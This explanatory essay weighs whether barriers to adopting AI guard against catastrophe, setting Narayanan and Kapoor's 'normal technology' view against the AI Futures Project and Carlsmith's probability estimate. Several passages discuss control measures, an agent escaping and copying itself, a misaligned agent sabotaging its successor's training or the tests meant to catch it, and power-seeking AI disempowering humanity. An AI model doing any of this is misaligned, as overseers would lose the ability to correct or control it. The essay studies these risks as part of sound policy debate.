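# Adoption Barriers as a Safeguard Against Catastrophic AI

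## The question and the terms needed to judge it

An adoption barrier is anything that slows or prevents the use of a new technology, such as its price, the law, its faults, or people's habits and distrust. Some writers on artificial intelligence think these barriers protect against catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI can do harm on that scale only at the end of a long chain of technical and social steps, and that slow people and institutions will stop or delay it along the way. Opponents reply that a few eager adopters are enough to cause a catastrophe, that people will hand over control willingly, or that some harms require no adoption.

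Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass death, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The term "loss of control" also covers milder events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scale that ranks events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A deviation is mild and easy to end. Bounded loss of control does serious damage, but people can contain it. Strict loss of control is severe, and people cannot readily interrupt it. A loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system takes consequential actions that its operators did not authorise, may fall anywhere on that scale, and most would fall far short of catastrophe.

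### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption occurs when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption spreads, and for a disruptive technology it can require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws. Each stage depends on the ones before it, but as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out, developers also learn from real use what to build next.

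Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has gone through all four stages inside the company that made it. The invention was Claude, a language model good enough at programming to work as an AI agent, which is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. An early chatbot gave a programmer a few lines to copy, whereas an agent edits the files itself, runs the program, and can pass hours of work to other agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best Claude model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later a successor could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

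The product came in February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code as a research preview. Adoption is the rise in Claude's share of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, which was a low single-digit percentage before the launch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's share was above 80% by May 2026 and above 90% by November. Diffusion is the change in the work around the tool. Engineers moved from typing code to directing and reviewing it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. Colleagues also began to deal with each other differently. One employee recalled that they used to trade small favours, such as getting a script to run, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

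Few organisations could move as fast as Anthropic, which built the tool itself, employs professional programmers, and had no outside supplier to vet. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarises Everett Rogers's classic five-step account of adoption, in which an adopter hears of a technology, comes to favour it, decides to use it, puts it into practice, and then confirms the choice or drops it. Most failures come in the last two steps, after the decision, so a signed contract for an AI system is weak evidence that anyone relies on the system.

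Deployment means that a developer makes a system available. A company can deploy a chatbot to the whole internet in a day, but users decide whether to use it and whether to reorganise anything around it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to the Chinese news site DoNews, relaying Bloomberg. That is adoption on a very large scale, but the number of users doesn't show how much they delegate to it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an older survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

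A system can also be heavily used without being publicly deployed. Developers use their own systems internally before releasing them, and they use some that they never release. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026.

Each stage calls for different evidence. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, pair invention with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), products with uplift studies (which compare people working with and without the tool), early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic statistics. A record benchmark score is therefore not evidence of diffusion, and productivity can stay flat even when models are capable.

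### What holds adoption back

Some barriers come from law, cost and engineering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the ones that believers in slow diffusion cite most: regulatory approval, liability, the labour of changing an organisation, and infrastructure. Unreliability is another barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-records company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing had relied partly on signs that the sepsis was already being treated. Tacit knowledge is also a barrier, because much of the knowledge an organisation relies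 on is in its employees' heads, where no AI system can read it.

Human-nature barriers are habit, caution, distrust, and the need for social approval. *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026) found several of these mixed together in universities. Staff who knew little about AI reported skill barriers. Respondents with ethical concerns also tended to see their own profession as vulnerable, which makes it hard to tell principled objections from defensive ones. Some respondents resisted AI because they believed academic work should not be done that way.

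In practice the two groups overlap. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 people, eight of whom described organisational inertia. Promising pilots stalled in review or procurement. This is an institutional barrier, but it persisted partly because people remembered earlier digital projects that had gone wrong. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but the mechanism is familiar. Distrust leads organisations to adopt procedures that can remain after the distrust has faded, and voters' unease can lead to legislation in the same way.

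It still helps to keep the groups apart, because different things would remove them.

| Barrier | Where it lies | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, privacy rules | Law | A new statute, a waiver, an emergency order |
| Liability | Law | Insurance, or a developer's promise to pay for damage |
| Price, infrastructure, training | Cost | Cheaper models, subsidies |
| Unreliability | Engineering | Better models, narrower tasks |
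| Tacit knowledge | Engineering and organisation | Systems that learn on the job |
| Slow procurement and review | Organisation | An order from above, a rival's success |
| Habit | People | A tool that fits the existing routine |
| Distrust, ethical objection | People | Good experience, persuasion |
| Need for social approval | People | Colleagues who already use it |

### Blocking, delaying and warning

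A barrier to adopting AI can block a catastrophe, delay it, or provide a warning. Suppose a government is considering letting AI agents run the national power grid. A law against this blocks any catastrophe that depends on AI running the grid, for as long as the law stands and the operators obey it. A three-year procurement process only delays the catastrophe, and the value of the delay depends on what engineers and officials do with the time. If they just wait, they face the same danger three years later with a more capable system. Operators who distrust the agents might insist on a trial in one small region. That may not block the national plan or delay it for long, but if the trial goes badly, it gives everyone a warning.

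Warnings have sometimes led to new barriers. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers that halt the market. This can happen only if the first failure is small enough to survive and visible enough to notice.

Whether a barrier blocks adoption or only delays it can depend on circumstances. For example, a ban that a government would suspend in a war blocks adoption in peacetime but delays it only briefly once war begins.

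Those who find safety in barriers usually count on several of them. The many-steps argument holds that AI catastrophe is unlikely, or at least slow, because many successive steps must all succeed. A risk is conjunctive if it needs every one of several conditions, as when a burglar must get past a gate, a door and a safe. It is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough, as when a house has three unlocked doors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a related engineering idea, defence in depth, as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards, so that if one fails the others still hold. Independence is hard to achieve because barriers can share a common cause of failure, which is a single event or pressure that weakens several of them at once. The outbreak of a war, for example, could lead a government to waive approval rules, shorten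 procurement and overrule cautious officers within the same week.

### Three kinds of route to catastrophe

How much a barrier matters depends on whose adoption the catastrophe requires. The routes that writers describe fall into three kinds.

**Wide adoption.** Ministries, banks, courts and power companies each hand decisions to AI systems, because the systems are usually right and because competitors have done the same. After some years nobody can run these institutions without AI, so people have no practical way to take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which broad adoption undermines human control through over-reliance. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a related path, accumulative risk, in which many separate AI-driven disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest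 shock sets off a collapse. She calls the sudden kind decisive risk. Paths like these depend on millions of separate choices to adopt AI, so nearly every barrier in the table is relevant to them.

Some routes to catastrophe require only a few powerful adopters. An army might give an AI system authority over its missile defences because it believes an adversary has done so. The public would have no say, and most firms in the country may still be using spreadsheets. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, names three adopters that matter most in its own scenario: the AI companies themselves, the government (above all politicians and their staff), and the military. A survey of the general public is nearly irrelevant to such routes, because they depend on the habits, rules and suspicions of a few hundred or a few thousand people.

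**No adoption beyond the developer, or one malicious user.** The developer's version depends on using AI to build AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) separates the open-ended form of this from bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed test set by someone else. In the open-ended form, the system would also change the tests and the process used to improve it. As an example of the bounded form, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was achieving a speed-up of about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times.

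No company has reached the full loop. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but did not work fully autonomously on any part that was measured. People still set the broad directions and approve consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry that, before the loop closes, a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could tamper with the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to catch the fault. The successor would then be more capable and have the same defect. This could happen before any customer had used the new model. The developer is the only adopter at that stage, so the only adoption barriers are how far its staff trust the agents and what they refuse to delegate.

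In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI company is one of several powerful institutions that adopt AI, whereas in Pistillo and colleagues' scenario, adoption by the company alone is enough for a catastrophe.

The malicious-use scenario requires only one person or a small group. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who used a model that way would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and get round the developer's safeguards. Some of these obstacles may be large, but they are not adoption barriers, because they don't depend on how willing other people are to use AI.

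## The argument that slow adoption protects us, and the reply that the fastest adopters decide

Adoption barriers should work best against catastrophes that require wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, April 2025) that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, so rapid progress in the laboratory need not bring rapid change elsewhere. They restated this thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that September. People can intervene at many points between an AI capability and its effects on society. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

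Safety is an outside limit that slowed the development of self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next improvement. But this took more than two decades, because every round put people at risk and developers could widen the trials only gradually. Other limits are institutional. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the plain drawbacks of failing to modernise it, and a more capable AI model would do little to change that.

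The argument also depends on separating capability from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. Many who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, fear that growing capability will give AI systems growing power and that people will then lose control. They doubt that anyone can stop capability from leading to power, so they put their hopes in alignment, training AI systems not to act against human interests even when they are powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capability grow but withhold power. Adoption barriers can help do this because an AI system usually gets authority over a bank or a power grid when somebody decides to grant it. The barriers help much less if a system can take power without being given it.

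Some of these limits are recommendations. The guide states that many limits "are (and should be)" external, and it describes its framework as much a prescription as a prediction. Limits that exist today are evidence about how the world works, but the recommended ones protect nobody until governments and firms build them.

### The evidence that adoption is slow

The main evidence comes from their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then make decisions about them. Examples include predicting who will commit a crime, who is a bad insurance risk, and which children are in danger of mistreatment. These applications are widespread, but most use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small number of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and the paper reports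 no use of transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Adoption therefore lags decades behind invention in uses where mistakes can ruin someone's life.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason for slow adoption. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it might fail outside testing. The paper's example is Epic's sepsis tool, which failed in hospitals. Regulation reinforces this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. The paper predicts that adoption will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

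The sepsis tool, however, is weak evidence that adoption barriers protect us. Its failure is a reason for doctors to be careful with such tools, but it failed after hospitals had installed it, with some harm to patients. The 50 applications are better evidence of restraint, although they all involve one type of decision, in which an institution chooses a formula and applies it to thousands of people.

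### The safety case rests mainly on control

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor base their safety case primarily on the claim that people can control AI without solving alignment, which they say doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. Slow adoption is instead central to their economic case, which is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. They add that the two arguments overlap so little that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

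Control in this sense means limiting what an AI system can do, whatever its goals are. For example, a company might have an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The company follows the principle of least privilege and gives the agent access only to the supplier account. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the total in one hour passes a set limit. The bank holds each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. A simpler and more reliable AI system watches for odd transfers and refers them to a person, and auditors test all of this before the agent starts work and periodically afterwards. The Knight Columbia essay recommends all these kinds of measures. It is sceptical of having a person approve every action, because the person tends to approve actions without checking them, or else the company loses business to a less careful rival.

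Adoption barriers still contribute to this safety case indirectly. Controls work only if someone installs them, and a hospital that fears lawsuits will ask for them before it buys. Slow adoption also gives engineers time to find out which controls work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the enforcement to come from the market, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their example is again self-driving cars. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo was the most conservative about deployment, had the best safety record, and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much these will hurt the company.

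They believe safety caused much of that difference in success, which is easy to accept in Cruise's case. But the example covers only four companies, all in an industry where everyone can see a crash and a regulator can revoke a licence. Their list of older industries is less reassuring. American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mine owners and early airlines all competed by cutting corners on safety, and they stopped when regulation forced them to bear the costs of their accidents. Buyers' caution did not protect the public in these industries, largely because buyers could not judge how safe the products were.

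The essay also names conditions under which its optimism could prove wrong. A company might be so powerful that its failure would bring down everyone else, for example if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. An obscure company's agent might escape and copy itself. Competitors might find the advantages of AI so great that they deploy it without proper oversight. The essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Most of these gaps concern catastrophes that need only a few adopters, or none outside the developer. For these, the essay relies on regulation, decentralising power, and resilience, meaning society's ability to adapt to unforeseen harms, and relies little on slow adoption by the general public.

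### The reply: look at the most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass the people who built them. Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most conservative actors, but that the most aggressive ones will set the speed of adoption.

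The AI Futures Project opens with the example of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In July 2025, an update that the AI Futures Project calls untested went live. For several hours Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse that included graphic sexual violence about its parent company's chief executive. The company briefly took it down and then put it back, and millions of people went on using it to settle questions of fact. The AI Futures Project asks how this could happen if fear of error keeps AI out of use for decades.

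The episode is good evidence about deployment, since a developer released a faulty system to an enormous audience and its users barely reacted. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes adoption, because nobody had put Grok in charge of anything dangerous, and a person who asks a chatbot about the news can ignore the answer. That same summer, however, xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed contracts worth $800 million with the US Defense Department. The AI Futures Project had not expected such contracts until late 2026. It admits that it does not know the details of military use, and a contract doesn't show which decisions a military leaves to AI.

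Its criticism of the 50 applications is more damaging. Prediction formulas of that kind were the AI of the 2010s. To install one, a hospital's medical director had to meet stakeholders, pay a supplier millions of dollars, hire experts to connect the software and send doctors for training. Any cautious person along the way could stop it. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot needs only a browser, and the hospital's procurement rules don't apply. One of the AI Futures Project's writers, a doctor in the San Francisco area, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues regularly type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. Professionals often use chatbots this way against their employers' policy.

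The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently used different questions and sampled different people, and neither measured how often doctors changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer. In both, some doctors had started using AI without waiting for their hospitals.

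The AI Futures Project identifies AI companies, governments and armed forces as the three key adopters. Little stops AI companies' staff from using a new model as soon as it exists, because the companies' internal work is lightly regulated and they know their own products best. In government, AI can influence the rules meant to slow it down, because politicians' staff may use it to write them. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025, which made little economic sense but matched the rates four popular chatbots recommended when people asked how to set a tariff policy. The government denied using AI to calculate the rates and did not say who had calculated them.

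Nobody has established that a chatbot set the tariffs, but a staffer could have obtained the formula in a single session. That session would barely change the share of working hours spent using AI, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, yet it could have affected the trade of most countries in the world. Hours of use are a sensible guide to productivity, which comes from many people each doing a little more, but a poor guide to AI's influence over a few very large decisions.

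### When the fastest adopter matters

Whether the fastest adopter decides the outcome depends on how far the harm spreads. If one hospital uses a bad diagnostic system, its own patients suffer, but patients at more cautious hospitals are protected. The total harm therefore depends on how many hospitals adopt the system. An army that hands its missile defences to an unreliable AI system, however, could start a war that kills people in countries that have never used AI. The risk then depends mainly on the most reckless army, and the caution of the others gives little protection.

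A fast adopter can also lead slower ones to speed up. A bank that would prefer to wait may copy a rival that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races occur, but expect them to stay within particular sectors, whose regulators can deal with them. This is plausible for cars and aircraft, but much less so for states, which have no regulator above them. In Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI With Arvind Narayanan*, an interviewer asks Narayanan whether a race with China could override the traditional brakes on deployment and bring the government and large technology companies dangerously close together. He calls this "absolutely something to worry about".

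Armies and ministries also face barriers to adoption. A participant in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* argues that getting a model into use will be hard in military and government settings as well as corporate ones, so having the best model on a company's servers isn't all that matters. This is a fair objection to the assumption that the most powerful institutions are also the quickest. A defence ministry may be eager to sign a contract and still take years to trust a system with a weapon. But some uses face fewer barriers than others. Officials can write a memo with a chatbot without any new equipment, and a bad memo can lead to a bad order.

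The AI Futures Project also disputes the other half of the safety case, which concerns control. It accepts that control measures are valuable early on, when AI systems are roughly as capable as people, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps keep humanity alive long enough to find something better. But it doubts that such measures would hold against a far more capable system working against its owners, whose position it compares to that of a spy agency. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have modest resources and that the software isn't secretly on their side. An intelligence agency faces hostile states, so it needs staff who aren't working for the enemy as well as good passwords. On this view, an AI system's goals matter as much as the security around it, so alignment is unavoidable.

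Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the comparison assumes an AI system much more capable than people who also use AI. They doubt such a system is possible in most fields that matter. In particular, they predict that AI will not greatly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Much of their confidence in control therefore depends on a forecast about capability, even though they present their framework as independent of how fast capability grows.

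### Access and user counts are not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide to those who see AI spreading at record speed by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. They argue that what matters is how many people use a new capability, for how long, and for what. For example, they report that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

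They also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until people's friends join. Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Threads, a social network that drew on Instagram's existing users, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but then proved somewhat disappointing. Curious people can try a product within two months, but an office needs longer to reorganise its work around it.

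The authors have also changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast. They first attributed the impression to a bias that makes the current upheaval look larger than earlier ones, but they now think it has a real cause. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections improved. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and everyone has to decide immediately whether to use it. They usually decide not to, but they are aware of making the decision.

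Later events weaken the figure of less than 1% as evidence of a lasting barrier. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to use a thinking model, and the guide notes that use of those models then rose dramatically. A gap that had lasted most of a year began to close because the developer changed a default setting, not because users had learned anything new or overcome any distrust. Some barriers that look like human habit are product features that a company can remove whenever it likes.

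The guide answers the economic claim persuasively, since headline user counts are weak evidence of how work has changed. It does not answer the AI Futures Project's main point, which would stand even if most people never used AI for anything important. The authors would probably say that this was never the disagreement. They complain in the guide that the reply, which they attribute to the writer Scott Alexander, mostly talks past them, and they decline to rebut it point by point. They do identify one difference, which is that Alexander considers recursive self-improvement central, whereas they think it would not lead to superintelligence because the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI would remain.

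Both sides have reason to be modest about predicting AI's social effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast in 2021 what AI would look like by 2026. The guide describes his technical predictions as eerily accurate, but his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as support for their view that capability does not determine impact. They also admit that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the delusions some users developed in long conversations with flattering chatbots. If social effects are this hard to foresee, it is also hard to know in advance which barriers to adoption will hold.

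### What the two camps agreed in November 2025

In July 2025 members of both groups attended a two-day workshop and tried to find something about the near future that they strongly disagreed about, but to their surprise they could not. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk that November and lists 11 points of agreement. Several depend on the idea of strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the signatories mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

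| Subject | What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | Industries will hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust AI and rebuild their workflows | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI deployed within a decade | It would not be a normal technology | Whether companies could build it in a laboratory, or would need slow feedback from the real world |
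| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could hold a superhuman system |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not have autonomous control over them | Whether a handover could make sense later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and perhaps catastrophic | Whether it would lead to an explosion in capability or run into outside bottlenecks |

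The signatories' examples of critical systems include data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. They would hardly have needed to make this a policy demand if they had been confident that human caution would keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Their agreement is evidence that informed people with very different expectations think handing such systems to AI would be a serious mistake, but it doesn't show that nobody will do it. No government or army signed the statement.

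The agreement on secret progress is harder to reconcile with the original thesis. If risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, rapid progress inside one company should not be very alarming until the company releases something. Asterisk reports that both camps object to secrecy because it would prevent oversight and coordination that might be necessary. People can therefore use the long causal chain to protect themselves only if they know what companies are developing. For the same reason, both camps call for independent audits, whistleblower protections, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry.

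Both camps also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because they expect direct benefits and think defenders who use AI will cope better with AI-assisted attacks. This limits the case for relying on adoption barriers for safety. A barrier that keeps AI out of a power company's control room may also stop the team that defends the control room against hackers from using AI.

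### Where the positions stood at the end of 2026

Narayanan returned to the subject in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He defends the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also offers new evidence about unreliability, the barrier that people mention most. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

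Two agents that each succeed 70% of the time can differ in how reliable they are. One may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks and keep the rest. The other may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score. The team therefore measured consistency separately, along with how well an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell that it has failed, and whether its failures are recoverable. Deleting a company's live database, for example, may not be. Narayanan concludes that for now a buyer can get only two of three properties in an agent: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without supervision.

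This gives organisations a sound reason for caution, which makes it a stronger barrier than habit. Developers are working hard to remove it, and Narayanan, the best-known advocate of these barriers, hopes they will succeed. He expects unreliability, tacit knowledge, awkward old computer systems and restrictive regulation to delay wide adoption but give way gradually over a couple of decades, and he thinks this would happen even if the models stopped improving.

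In the keynote, Narayanan considers a future in which AI systems own and run companies, hiring and firing people. He thinks this would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government whether or not the AI was aligned, which is the question that worries others. He thinks preventing it will take hard work, policy and politics, not just people's natural reluctance. He also describes being tempted in his own work to treat AI agents as black boxes, and fears this temptation could lead people to give up control gradually.

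In October 2026, Narayanan took the argument to a wider audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of the *New York Times* podcast The Ezra Klein Show. Klein asked whether AI is a kind of alien mind, for which history is no guide, or is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that history can guide us. Narayanan holds the second view. The episode's title sums up the older distinction between what an AI system can do and what it has the power to do.

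A month later he, Kapoor and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani founded a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast its capabilities improve. The third is that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that managing the risks requires a broad range of defences. Alignment is only one of these, and they argue that resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

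The founders place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck. It includes many heads of AI companies and, to the founders' surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. The other group treats existing professions and rules as fixed, and often works to limit adoption. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They also want to find ways to make drug testing faster. So the writers most often quoted on slow adoption are trying to speed up much of it. They think some barriers are useful and others wasteful, and they look mainly to resilience for protection.

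Recursive self-improvement remains the largest uncertainty in Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Elsewhere in the guide they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. Someone who relies on their argument for safety therefore has little reason to expect that, if it fails, the barriers will be only slightly weaker than hoped.

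They expect to be right because a self-improving AI system would still face limits in the outside world. In the keynote, Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where a new treatment often requires trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computation can replace them. This argument is convincing for cures but less so for catastrophes, because a person or an AI system that meant to do harm would not wait for a clinical trial or apply for approval. Many of the limits restrain only people who follow the rules. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligent system could help its developer get around the other limits, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

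STABL's founders now aim to settle the question by testing. They first asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The founders plan to repeat the tests with better models. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a November 2026 conversation in which Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil, who does not expect full automation until about 2040, put it at around 20%. Even Erdil's estimate implies about a one in five chance that the kind of discontinuity Narayanan excludes from his framework will happen within a little over two years.

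## What multiplying the chances of many steps can and cannot show

If an AI catastrophe requires a long series of steps, and any of them might fail, it seems natural to multiply their chances together and expect a small result. The rule for doing this is the chain rule of probability. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The chance that all three happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B in a world where A has happened, times the chance of C in a world where both have. The rule has no exceptions and extends to any number of events.

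People go wrong when they multiply the chances of several steps without asking how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a jar contains only red sweets, only green ones or only blue ones, and each is equally likely. The chance of drawing three blue sweets in a row is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest are too. Multiplying a third by a third by a third gives 1 in 27, which is far too low. Barriers to AI may be linked in a similar way. If a government has just waived its safety rules for one AI system, that is evidence of how it will treat the next.

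### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and left in 2025 for Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. He estimated how likely it was that AI systems with three properties would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably accurately what they would gain by having power over people.

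| Premise | Chance, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
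| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 2, 3 and 4 involve adoption. The second depends on whether anyone has good reason to use these systems, and the third on whether a dangerous one would still attract buyers. On the third, Carlsmith expects public backlash, regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to make decision-makers wary of systems they are unsure about. On the fourth, he gives a 35% chance that the damage never reaches a trillion dollars, partly because smaller accidents should have provoked a response by then. He also expects the least responsible actors to go ahead anyway, and others to follow for fear of being left behind.

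His 5% therefore already includes a discount for human caution. Someone who accepts the figure and then lowers it again because institutions are slow to adopt AI is counting the same barriers twice.

Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he put optimistic and pessimistic values into the six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also treats the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like that.

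In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Small changes to those figures are enough to produce such a rise. In late 2026, with AI companies already running tens of thousands of agents on their own research, premises 1 and 2 seem much more likely than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall estimate of 9.9%. But the other four may need to change too. If such systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to make them safe, which makes premise 3 more likely.

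### The multiple-stage fallacy

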